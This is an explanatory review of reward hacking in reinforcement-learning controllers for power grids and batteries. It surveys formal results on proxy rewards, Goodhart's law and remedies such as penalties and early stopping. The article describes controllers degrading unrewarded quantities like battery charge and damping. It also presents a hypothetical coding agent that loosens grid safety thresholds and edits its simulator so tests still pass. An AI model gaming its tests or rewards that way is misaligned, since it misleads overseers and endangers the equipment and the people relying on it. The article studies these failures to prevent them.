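# How reinforcement-learning controllers exploit what their rewards leave out in power grids and other physical systems

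## What a learned controller is rewarded for and what it can ignore

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score after each one, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have tried it on electricity networks, motors, heating systems, wind farms, road traffic and insulin pumps. In every case somebody has to define the score, which covers only part of what matters about the equipment. A grid controller can score perfectly on supplying customers while it drains a battery, holds voltages at the edge of their permitted range, or leaves the network prone to oscillation.

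Researchers disagree about how serious this gap is and how to fix it. Some argue that strong optimisation will eventually turn any omission into damage. Others think designers can repair the reward by subtracting penalties for whatever they left out. A third group would take physical limits out of the reward and enforce them separately as constraints. The evidence for power grids comes mostly from simulation because such controllers are still little used on real networks, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026).

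### The control loop

At each step the controller receives the *state*, a list of measurements, and returns an *action*. The *policy*, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns measurements into actions. The action and outside events, such as a jump in demand, move the system to a new state. The designer's formula then turns the result into one number, the *reward* for that step.

In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026) built a small example of such a loop on a simulated nine-node test grid. The state lists which lines are in service, generator output, voltage settings, the demand at each load, and how heavily each line and transformer is loaded. The policy can take one action per step: switch a line, move a generator's output by up to 50 MW, change a voltage setting, or do nothing.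 The reward subtracts 25 points for each overload and smaller amounts for the cost of the adjustments, and adds points for well-damped oscillations. The designers tuned these weights by hand.

The training algorithm maximises the *discounted return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, averaged over chance events. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Papadopoulos and colleagues set it to 0.99 over episodes of 20 steps, so the last reward of an episode still counts about 83% as much as the first. An action that lowers the immediate reward can therefore be the best one if it prevents an overload ten steps later.

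Early in training, the policies repeatedly drove the grid into conditions for which the power-flow calculation failed. Each failure incurred a penalty of 10,000 points, and episodes ended thousands of points below zero. The algorithm raised the probability of actions that had led to higher returns, and after 500,000 steps all ten policies scored above zero. The algorithm's only information about good and bad outcomes was the reward, which came with no explanation of what an overload is or why it is bad.

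A conventional controller starts from equations instead. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form, in which the operator minimises a running cost subject to the physics of the system, equalities such as the balance of power at every node, and inequalities such as limits on line flows and voltages. A solver looks for the lowest-cost plan that meets all these conditions, so a voltage limit holds, as far as the model is accurate, even if the cost contains no voltage term. Chen and colleagues point out that in standard reinforcement learning such limits are "not modeled explicitly". They influence the policy only if breaking them lowers the reward.

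A solver can also violate a limit that nobody included in its equations, and it needs an accurate model and a lot of computing. Once stability requirements are added, the optimisation is typically tractable only for small, simplified grids, and generally too slow for real-time use even there, according to Papadopoulos and colleagues. A trained network is appealing largely because it returns an action almost at once.

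### The quantities an operator has to watch

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three duties of every grid operator: balance generation and load, keep voltages in a safe range, and keep lines within their thermal limits.

Generation has to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators give up some of their stored energy and slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its nominal 50 or 60 hertz. Surplus generation raises the frequency. Voltage, unlike frequency, differs from place to place in the network. Engineers express it as a fraction of its nominal value ("per unit"), and a common band is 0.95 to 1.05.

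Lines have thermal limits because current heats them, and an overheated line sags towards the ground and can damage the equipment around it. Operators track each line's loading, which is its flow divided by its limit, and a value above 1 is an overload. Physics determines the route power takes, so when a line fails, its flow spreads over the remaining lines. For example, if two identical parallel lines each have a limit of 100 MW and carry 60 MW, both are within their limits, and the grid meets the N-0 criterion, which applies with everything in service. If one line fails, the other has to carry 120 MW. The grid therefore fails the stricter N-1 criterion, which requires it to survive the loss of any single component. Real operators typically work to N-1.

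A grid with a battery also has a *state of charge*, the energy left in the battery as a share of its capacity. Unlike line loading, the state of charge carries over from one moment to the next, so energy that the battery delivers now is unavailable later.

After a disturbance, the generators of a grid swing against one another, and the *damping ratio* measures how much these swings shrink from one to the next. To calculate it, engineers linearise the grid's equations around its present operating point, which gives a growth rate σ (negative if the swing dies away) and a frequency ω for each pattern of swinging. The damping ratio is ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²). Each swing is about 60% as large as the one before it at ζ = 0.08, and about 39% as large at ζ = 0.15. If ζ is negative, the swings grow. The grid's stability depends on the pattern with the lowest damping ratio.

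Actions that damp oscillations in a power grid can also affect its voltage. Before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators took steps to calm poorly damped oscillations. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues' summary of the expert panel's final report, those steps appear to have contributed to a fast rise in voltage and then to a cascade of disconnecting power stations. Human operators made these decisions, but a learned policy rewarded only for damping would not be penalised for raising the voltage in the same way.

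### Why a quantity goes unrewarded

An *unrewarded variable* is a physical quantity that matters to the operator but does not appear in the reward. A variable can become unrewarded in three ways, which require different fixes.

Sometimes a reward leaves something out because nobody measures it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) lists hard-to-measure sources of value as one cause of incomplete objectives, along with designer error and high engineering cost. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a city that monitors speeds only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive, which pushes congestion onto local streets. This category is less clear-cut in simulation, because a simulator can compute quantities that the controller never receives. In the Danish study, the state omits the damping ratio, but the simulator calculates it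 at every step, so the designers could reward it during training.

In other cases the designer has a measurement but leaves it out of the reward. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for grid control, includes a local distribution network in which the reward is the negative of the power lost in the lines. Voltage enters as a separate violation cost, outside the reward, although lowering the losses often pushes voltages towards the edges of their allowed band. Leaving a measurement out can also affect when a controller acts. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a controller that observes both line loadings and voltages, but its learned part acts only when the highest line loading indicates danger. A voltage problem on a lightly loaded network would not trigger it.

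The simulator may also leave the quantity out entirely. Much research on learned grid control uses Grid2Op, the simulator behind a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE began in 2019. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that in these competitions the simulator itself handles voltage control and the balance between generation and load. Its time steps last five minutes, so it would miss a swing between generators that grows or dies within seconds. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) count the training environment as part of the task specification for this reason. They describe simulator flaws as a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer makes wrong assumptions about the physics, often without realizing they are making any.

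Rewriting the reward is enough only when the quantity it leaves out is already measured or simulated. Otherwise, designers first need a sensor or an estimate to supply the missing measurement, or a better simulator to model the missing physics.

### Proxy reward, true objective and reward hacking

The *true objective* is everything the operator cares about, whether or not the reward includes it. A reward that captures only part of it is a *proxy reward*. Pan and colleagues observe that designers use proxies because proxies are easier to measure or optimise than the true objective. A policy that does well on the proxy but poorly on the true objective is usually said to be *reward hacking*.

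*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) reserved "reward hacking" for clever solutions that game the reward formula, such as a cleaning robot that switches off its camera so that it finds no mess. It used "negative side effect" for damage to things the formula omits, such as a vase that a robot knocks over because the direct path is faster. Most of the grid cases would be side effects in that vocabulary, but later authors mostly use "reward hacking" for both.

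*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, and surveys such as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still draw on it. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′), where J is a policy's expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Leaving something out of the proxy does not always make this possible. Suppose a household robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards two of the rooms and omits the third, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If the proxy rewards only one room, the attic, then cleaning just the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning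 the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but a lower true return (1 versus 2).

This definition is very strict as a test for real projects, because one bad exchange anywhere among the allowed policies is enough to fail it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead starts from a *base policy*, such as present practice. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces, and hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it would be under the base policy. The correlation requirement also excludes cases such as the true reward with its sign reversed, which will produce terrible behaviour but which nobody would call a proxy.

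Imperfect proxy rewards are not always harmful in practice. Pan and colleagues built nine for four simulated tasks; five lowered the true reward and four did not.

### Two sources and one control step

This example illustrates a single control step and is not meant to model a real plant. Demand is 10 MW. A battery supplies b MW and a generator supplies g MW, both nonnegative, so the imbalance is e = 10 − b − g. The battery holds 5 MWh when full. The operator wants supply to match demand and some charge to be left for later, but the reward does not include charge.

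The table compares four ways of meeting the demand exactly, under two rewards. The first, −e², depends only on balance. The second, −e² − 0.1g², also penalizes running the generator, as a designer might do to save fuel.

| Battery b | Generator g | −e² | −e² − 0.1g² | Full battery lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0 MW | 0 | 0 | 30 minutes |
| 5 MW | 5 MW | 0 | −2.5 | 1 hour |
| 2 MW | 8 MW | 0 | −6.4 | 2.5 hours |
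| 0 MW | 10 MW | 0 | −10 | no discharge |

Under −e², every row earns the same reward, so the split depends on accidents of training, such as the neural network's random starting values. One training run might settle on 2 MW from the battery and another on 9 MW, which would empty the battery in 33 minutes. This is *neglect*, where a variable drifts because the reward does not depend on it.

The reward −e² − 0.1g² has a single optimum, b = 10 and g = 0, which empties the battery in half an hour. This is *exploitation*, meaning that the policy degrades an unrewarded variable because doing so earns reward. The size of the fuel term doesn't change the optimum, so even with 0.0001 in place of 0.1, it is still best to take all the power from the battery. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment may express indifference to the rest, and that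 its optimiser might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage".

On a given day, neglect can do as much damage as exploitation, but an experimenter should see different results. Under exploitation, the omitted variable should move in the same harmful direction in run after run, better optimisation should make it worse, and restoring it should lower the reward. Under neglect, it should scatter or follow outside disturbances, and the operator could restore it without lowering the reward. Papadopoulos and colleagues described neglect when they set the weight on damping to zero, kept everything else the same, and called the damping that remained a "passive side effect" of the grid's own dynamics.

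The formal definitions do not separate a reward that pushes a controller to drain the battery from one that merely ignores the charge. Under the plain reward −e², emptying the battery (b = 10, g = 0) scores 0.01 higher than using the generator (b = 0, g = 9.9), while an operator who values charge prefers the generator. The reward and the operator's preference are therefore a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, although the plain reward does not push the controller towards the battery. The test of Laidlaw and colleagues depends on the result, so a controller can fail it through an unlucky drift below present practice as well as through a systematic drain. The *control incentive* in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the distinction. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) developed it into the "instrumental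 control incentive", which exists when a decision can affect the reward through a given variable. Within the single step, battery use changes the charge but the charge does not affect the reward, so neither formula creates an incentive to control it. Under the fuel-saving formula, the charge runs down as a by-product of saving fuel.

Over many steps, the battery's charge does affect the reward, because an empty battery cannot help meet the next step's demand. If the same demand lasts an hour, draining the battery first leaves the generator to carry the full load for the last 30 minutes, which the squared fuel term penalizes heavily. Spreading the 5 MWh evenly over the hour earns a higher reward, but the battery still ends up empty because the reward gives no value to leftover energy.

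*Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that subtracts line losses, wasted renewable energy and the net energy flowing from the grid into storage, which is a proxy for battery inefficiency. Discharging the battery therefore raises the reward. Over a whole episode, ignoring discounting, most charging and discharging cancels, leaving a penalty for the energy the battery actually lost and a bonus for finishing with less charge than at the start. We can't tell from the formula alone whether a policy trained on it will empty the battery, because the other terms may outweigh the bonus.

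## The view that an incomplete objective will be exploited

Some researchers would expect a well-trained policy to leave that battery empty. Their argument goes back to *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment that the computer scientist Stuart Russell posted on the website Edge in November 2014, in a discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier had argued that the danger lies in actuators, the devices through which a program acts on the physical world, and that what controls them matters little. Russell (2014) located the danger in the objective. If a system optimises n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable, as it was for King Midas.

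If moving an ignored variable helps even slightly with something in the objective, the system pushes that variable to an extreme, because no term penalises further movement. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, questions how general this is. The claim is probably right when the system pushes the variables in its objective to unusually high or low values, but it is less obvious when they only have to reach plausible ones. Much of grid control is of the second sort, since the operator wants a frequency of 50 hertz and a voltage near 1.0 per unit. But minimising variance can also be dangerous, as the reply's title indicates. For example, a battery might easily keep the frequency within 0.1 hertz of its target, but have to charge and discharge almost constantly to keep it within 0.001 hertz.

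### One budget for everything

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built a model in which the ignored variables go to extremes. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute that people care about. The true utility U(s) rises with every attribute, and each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. A single constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, represents physical limits. C also rises with every attribute, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The proxy rewards only J of the L attributes, and the optimiser can take any feasible path along which the proxy eventually approaches its highest attainable value.

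Their example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), and the true utility is their sum. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the optimiser raises revenue and engagement and lowers the other two, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero. An observer who checked only while the total was rising would conclude that the proxy was working well.

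Theorem 1 covers the general case. If the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it rewards, and if the state converges to some point s\*, then every omitted attribute k ends at its floor, s\*ₖ = bₖ. To prove this by contradiction, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its floor at s\*. Lower it by a small amount ε. Because C rises with every attribute, this frees part of the budget, which the optimiser can use to raise a rewarded attribute by some δ > 0. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, because the proxy includes the attribute that rose but not the one that fell. So s\* did not maximise the proxy, which is a contradiction.

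This is exploitation rather than neglect. The shared budget guarantees that lowering an omitted attribute always pays, so the attribute can't simply drift.

Theorem 1 does not establish that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it unsurprising and note that the end state "may not even be suboptimal", since people might gladly give up all of one attribute for enough of another. Their Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss becomes harmful. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which means roughly that a large enough move in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any level u, however low, there is a threshold such that if the attribute's floor lies below it, optimisation eventually lowers the true utility to u or less.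 Without compactness, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this result does not hold.

Diminishing returns are enough to produce compactness, given some technical conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of budget used. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, early trades can be worth making, but later ones give up more and more of a scarce attribute for one that is already plentiful.

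### Why more training can make things worse

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave an explanation that doesn't need a shared budget. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* η, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return J(π) = η · R is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state and action. The occupancy measures that policies can produce form a convex polytope Ω, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never act at random. A reward is an arrow in this space, and training pushes the policy as far along the arrow as Ω allows. They measure how much the proxy and the true reward disagree by the angle θ between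 their arrows, after projecting both onto the space that Ω occupies. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The same picture shows why hackability, in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, is hard to avoid. Whenever the two arrows point in different directions, some direction leads forward along the proxy's arrow and backward along the true reward's arrow. Moving a policy in the interior of Ω a short way in that direction raises its proxy return and lowers its true return, so the two rewards are hackable. Leaving a term out of a reward normally changes the direction of its arrow and so makes the pair hackable. According to Karwowski and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues proved that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, in any environment and for any true reward.

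For the household robot with three rooms, two of them rewarded, raising the proxy return never lowered the true return, but only because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. If it may also act at random, it could switch from cleaning only the unrewarded room to cleaning one rewarded room half the time and no others. Its proxy return would rise from 0 to 0.5, and its true return would fall from 1 to 0.5.

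To determine whether training will make such an exchange, Karwowski and colleagues follow the path of steepest ascent, which they expect most training algorithms to approximate. In a two-dimensional example, Ω is a flat region, and the rewards are arrows of length 1, with the proxy pointing east and the true reward pointing north-east, 45° away. From a starting policy in the interior, training moves east, and each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy return and about 0.71 (cos 45°) to the true return. The path then hits an edge of Ω that runs 60° south of east. Each unit of movement along this edge still adds 0.5 to the proxy return, but changes the true return by about −0.26 (cos 105°). If the edge ran only 30° south of east, the true return would keep rising.

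Optimising a proxy can help until the policy reaches the boundary of the feasible set Ω, and can do harm after that. Each new face of Ω the policy reaches turns its path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows with more optimisation.

The stopping rule uses the same angles. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy, it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true reward, and the true return can't fall while that sum stays below 90°. The designer therefore needs an upper bound on θ and stops at the first step where

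(J_proxy(πᵢ₊₁) − J_proxy(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R_proxy‖,

where ‖R_proxy‖ is the length of the projected proxy arrow. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in behaviour. In the map example the threshold is sin 45°, or about 0.71. The rule stops at the 60° edge, where the gain is 0.5, and carries on along the 30° edge, where it is 0.87.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this drop happens in small artificial problems, such as grid worlds, trees and random transition tables, with up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at different distances from it. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends heavily on how they drew the rewards, and a random blend is a poor stand-in for a reward that omits one physical quantity, so it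 is weak evidence of the rate in power grids. But it is evidence against any claim that over-optimising an imperfect proxy always does harm.

### Small errors and missing information

A drop is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small, but a nearly correct reward can still be unsafe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. The policy can stay or move. Leaving the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε per step, and the system returns to the common state after reaching the goal.

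Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A policy that always moves on earns a true average of about 0.97 per step, the best possible. Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1 because passing through it is a step towards the goal. Staying there forever then earns 5 per step under the proxy, while moving on earns about 1.03. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay, which earns a true average of −1, the worst possible.

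Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens in their example whenever the proxy mixes in at least some fixed fraction of a state's *value*, the future reward that state leads to, provided that M is large enough and ε small enough. The policy can visit the goal so rarely that the feasible region is almost flat, and a slight turn of the arrow moves the optimum to a different corner. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding states are easy to stay in. Rewarding a grid controller for keeping its battery charged to prepare for a peak in demand could fit that description. A policy might collect that reward by keeping the battery full right through the peak.

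In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) went on to ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a reward safe. They consider rewards that score only outcomes, and an agent competent enough to find the best policy for whatever reward it receives. They compare two baselines. The first follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world, such as an untrained network. The second competently optimises a reward chosen without any knowledge of what people want. In the settings they consider, the second does much worse, and they count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between the performance of the two baselines.

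Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true reward if performance is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · d(V†, q).

Here p is the highest *attainability* of any outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent aiming for that outcome achieves it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The number q is the average performance of the best uninformed reward plus half a standard deviation. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q, and it grows as q approaches zero. For example, V† = 0.5 and q = 0.01 give d ≈ 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits.

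Marklund and colleagues illustrate a possible failure with a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The researchers estimate that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one is unlikely to be attainable.

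The bound in the main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a voltage of 1.06 is bad reveals nothing about 1.07. This assumption fits a physical plant badly. Marklund and colleagues list it as a limitation and offer a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward. They argue that the required information stays large if no group is much easier to attain than its individual members. But a competent controller can reach the group "every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05" almost every time. With p close to 1, the minimum information in the example above drops from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3.

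The premise that ignorant behaviour is harmless is also doubtful when an agent controls a physical system directly. A coding agent acting at random would rarely get a change accepted, but the untrained grid policies of Papadopoulos and colleagues failed often and badly. The argument is much more convincing for an agent that can rewrite a grid's software than for a small network that chooses among fixed switching actions.

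### Which physical quantities fit the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes that giving up some of an omitted attribute frees something the optimiser can turn into reward. Stored energy fits this assumption well. A megawatt-hour taken from the battery is one the generator need not produce, so a controller can save fuel by giving up charge.

Other quantities fit this view less well. Voltage has an upper and a lower limit, so more isn't always better. A designer could replace it with the margin to the nearest limit, but that margin peaks at 0.05 when the voltage is 1.00, and it can be widened without worsening anything the reward includes. The damping ratio depends on the whole operating point of the grid. An action that relieves an overloaded line may raise or lower the damping ratio, and no fixed budget forces a trade-off between the two.

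Some omitted quantities improve along with the rewarded ones. The heat lost in a line grows with the square of the current, so a policy rewarded only for relieving heavily loaded lines will often cut losses as well. In the model, C then no longer rises with every attribute. Lowering the omitted quantity frees no budget, so the exchange in the proof can't take place. The omitted quantity may still worsen later, once training has used up the actions that improve both and further gains require a trade. This is the turn at the edge of Ω in the geometric account, which makes no assumption about budgets.

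The theorem also assumes that the proxy can always increase further, which isn't true of many control rewards. A penalty on the squared imbalance between supply and demand can't improve once the imbalance is zero, and a penalty for overloads disappears once every line is below its limit. Once a policy reaches the maximum reward, it gains nothing by degrading something else, so the omitted quantity is merely neglected. But designers usually add a penalty for fuel, line losses or adjustments, and even a tiny weight on such a term can restore the incentive to degrade the omitted quantity, as the fuel term did in the two-source example.

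The harm also depends on how bad the floor is. An empty battery is as low as charge can go, and if the grid can recharge it overnight, the loss may be tolerable. Theorem 1 would still apply, but the damage would stop well short of disaster. The floor for damping is much worse, since growing oscillations can disconnect power stations. The argument is strongest for a quantity that competes for a shared budget and has a disastrous floor, but each of the two standard examples meets only one of these conditions. Charge competes for a budget but has a floor that an operator can often tolerate, while damping can fall to a disastrous level but has no obvious budget to compete for. The battery charge of an isolated network with no other source of backup would meet both conditions.

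Finally, the model assumes that optimisation runs to completion. Neural-network policies usually stop short of the best proxy value, and experiments such as those of Pan and colleagues on traffic and insulin are needed to test whether stronger training causes the damage.

### When the proxy's error does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that the danger of using a proxy depends more on the shape of its error than on the error's size. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They then consider selecting candidates, such as policies, by their score on M, and examine how the average G of the selected candidates changes as the selection becomes stricter.

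| Goal G | Error ξ | Effect of stricter selection on M |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Normal, independent of G | G keeps rising on average, though M tells top candidates apart less and less well |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent of G | G rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent of G | G rises, then falls back to the level of a random choice |
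| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | M remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | M and G become negatively correlated among the top candidates |
| No lower limit | Mean zero, with a thicker tail where G is worse | Average G falls without limit |

A thin-tailed error rarely produces a very high score on the measure M by itself, so a candidate with such a score probably also does well on the goal G. If huge errors are more common than huge successes, most of the top candidates owe their scores to error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call over-optimisation the *weak* form of Goodhart's law when it is merely useless and the *strong* form when it is harmful.

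Errors of the same size can have very different effects depending on their distribution. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If ε = 0.2, the correlation between M and G is 0.98. With normal distributions, M remains a useful guide until selection keeps only about four candidates in a million. With a power-law error, selection can become counterproductive once it keeps less than a share of roughly ε, which here is the top 20%. By the same rule of thumb, safely selecting the top 1% would require ε = 0.01, or a correlation of 0.99995.

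If the reward M counts everything except the damage to a piece of equipment, then M exceeds the true goal G by exactly that damage. The error ξ is therefore largest where the true result is worst, and the assumption that ξ is independent of G fails. This resembles the case in the last row of the table, for which El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average value of G can become infinitely bad even though the error averages zero at every level of G.

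Physical limits bound the loss, since a battery can only be emptied and a motor can only be destroyed once. For a single component, this bound makes the extreme result irrelevant. It is less reassuring for a connected grid, where disconnecting one power station can overload or destabilise the others. The largest possible loss is then the whole network, and a designer who has seen the grid only on ordinary days has little evidence about how likely very large losses are.

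### Stopping, limiting and revising

Stopping early is the remedy with the clearest guarantee. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, their stopping rule prevented the drop in every case. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even though most would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

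The guarantee holds only if θ is an upper bound, and in the worst case a bound that is too low gives no protection. This is a problem for omitted quantities, because a designer who has forgotten about damping will also underestimate how far the reward is from the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ directly if the true reward can be evaluated by some expensive method, such as expert judgement. A detailed grid simulation might work, but only for the quantities it includes.

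Marklund and colleagues proved a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy that, when optimised to a limited degree, does better than the best uninformed policy. Too much optimisation leads to catastrophe, while without any the policy does not improve. The theorem does not show how to find the right level. They write that, in practice, developers limit optimisation by ending training early or by keeping the policy close to a trusted one.

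A second approach is to restrict how the policy may affect things outside its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if every omitted attribute keeps its starting value, a suitably chosen proxy equals the true utility in every state the optimiser can reach, so improving the proxy also improves true utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. In physical systems, some of these attributes also have to change. A battery is useless if its charge must stay constant, so the designer has to decide how much change to allow, which requires already having the battery in mind.

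The remaining proposal is to keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a human inspect the state at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off. Without further assumptions, no improvement can be guaranteed, and the only safe choice is to switch the optimiser off immediately, because it could do enormous damage for a tiny gain in the proxy. They therefore assume an *efficient* optimiser, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as the rewarded ones require. The human then rewards the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that matter most in the present state. True utility is certain to improve for a while, and the human picks a new set before it stops improving. If the optimiser can also hold all the other attributes fixed, the human can reach the best attainable state by rewarding the most and the least sensitive attributes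 together and updating the choice at each inspection.

All of this requires the machine to change the world slowly enough for people to react. A grid can change too quickly for this, since a battery can run down or an oscillation can grow long before anyone has written a new reward and retrained the policy. Engineers can still revise the reward between training runs in a simulator, where a drained battery does no harm, and add whatever they find missing before the policy controls real equipment. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch a reward against any particular failure once someone has identified it, but they object that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. This objection is plausible for an agent that can edit protection settings and its own tests, but much less so for a policy that can only switch a few lines and adjust a few generators.

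## The view that penalties can complete the reward

Designers who have to protect a distribution network or a battery already know some of the ways it can fail. Standards set the permitted voltage band, manufacturers state how much current a line or transformer can carry, and maintenance crews know which switches wear out first. If designers know most of the quantities that matter, they can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever one of them gets worse.

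Control engineers worked this way long before reinforcement learning. The linear–quadratic regulator, a standard design since the 1960s, minimises a running total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where x lists how far each quantity is from its target, u lists how hard each actuator works, and Q and R are matrices of weights the engineer chooses. To make the controller use a valve less, the engineer raises that valve's weight in R.

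The general form in reinforcement learning is

r = r_task − w₁φ₁ − w₂φ₂ − …

Each penalty function φᵢ measures how bad one quantity is, and its weight wᵢ sets how much that counts against the task. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses a reward of this kind to train policies that reconnect customers after an outage. The reward has a positive term for newly restored power and separate penalties for power lost in the lines and for the combined size of all constraint violations.

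### The shape of a penalty

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation. With a voltage limit of 1.05, it penalizes 1.051 as much as 1.10. A small correction can remove the whole penalty when the voltage is just above the limit, but when the voltage is far above it, bringing it halfway back doesn't reduce the penalty. The training algorithm then has little to learn from until it happens to try an action that ends the violation.

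A penalty that grows linearly beyond a limit falls by the same amount for each equal reduction in the violation. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) applies such a penalty when a policy's action would take a battery past its minimum or maximum charge. The penalty is zero within the permitted range, so it gives the policy no incentive to keep the charge well above the minimum.

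A quadratic penalty is very small for small violations but grows quickly as they get larger. If the voltage limit is 1.05, going from 1.06 to 1.10 multiplies a linear penalty by 5 and a quadratic one by 25, but a voltage of 1.051 incurs almost no quadratic penalty. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of benchmark planning problems, adds a fixed penalty to the quadratic term for unmet electricity demand, so that small shortfalls also incur a noticeable penalty.

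A barrier penalty takes effect before the policy reaches the limit. It is usually −log m, where m is the remaining margin, and it grows without bound as m approaches zero. This keeps the policy away from the limit, but it can also make the policy give up other reward to keep margin that the operator doesn't need. The logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, which a policy will sometimes cross during training, so designers use finite substitutes.

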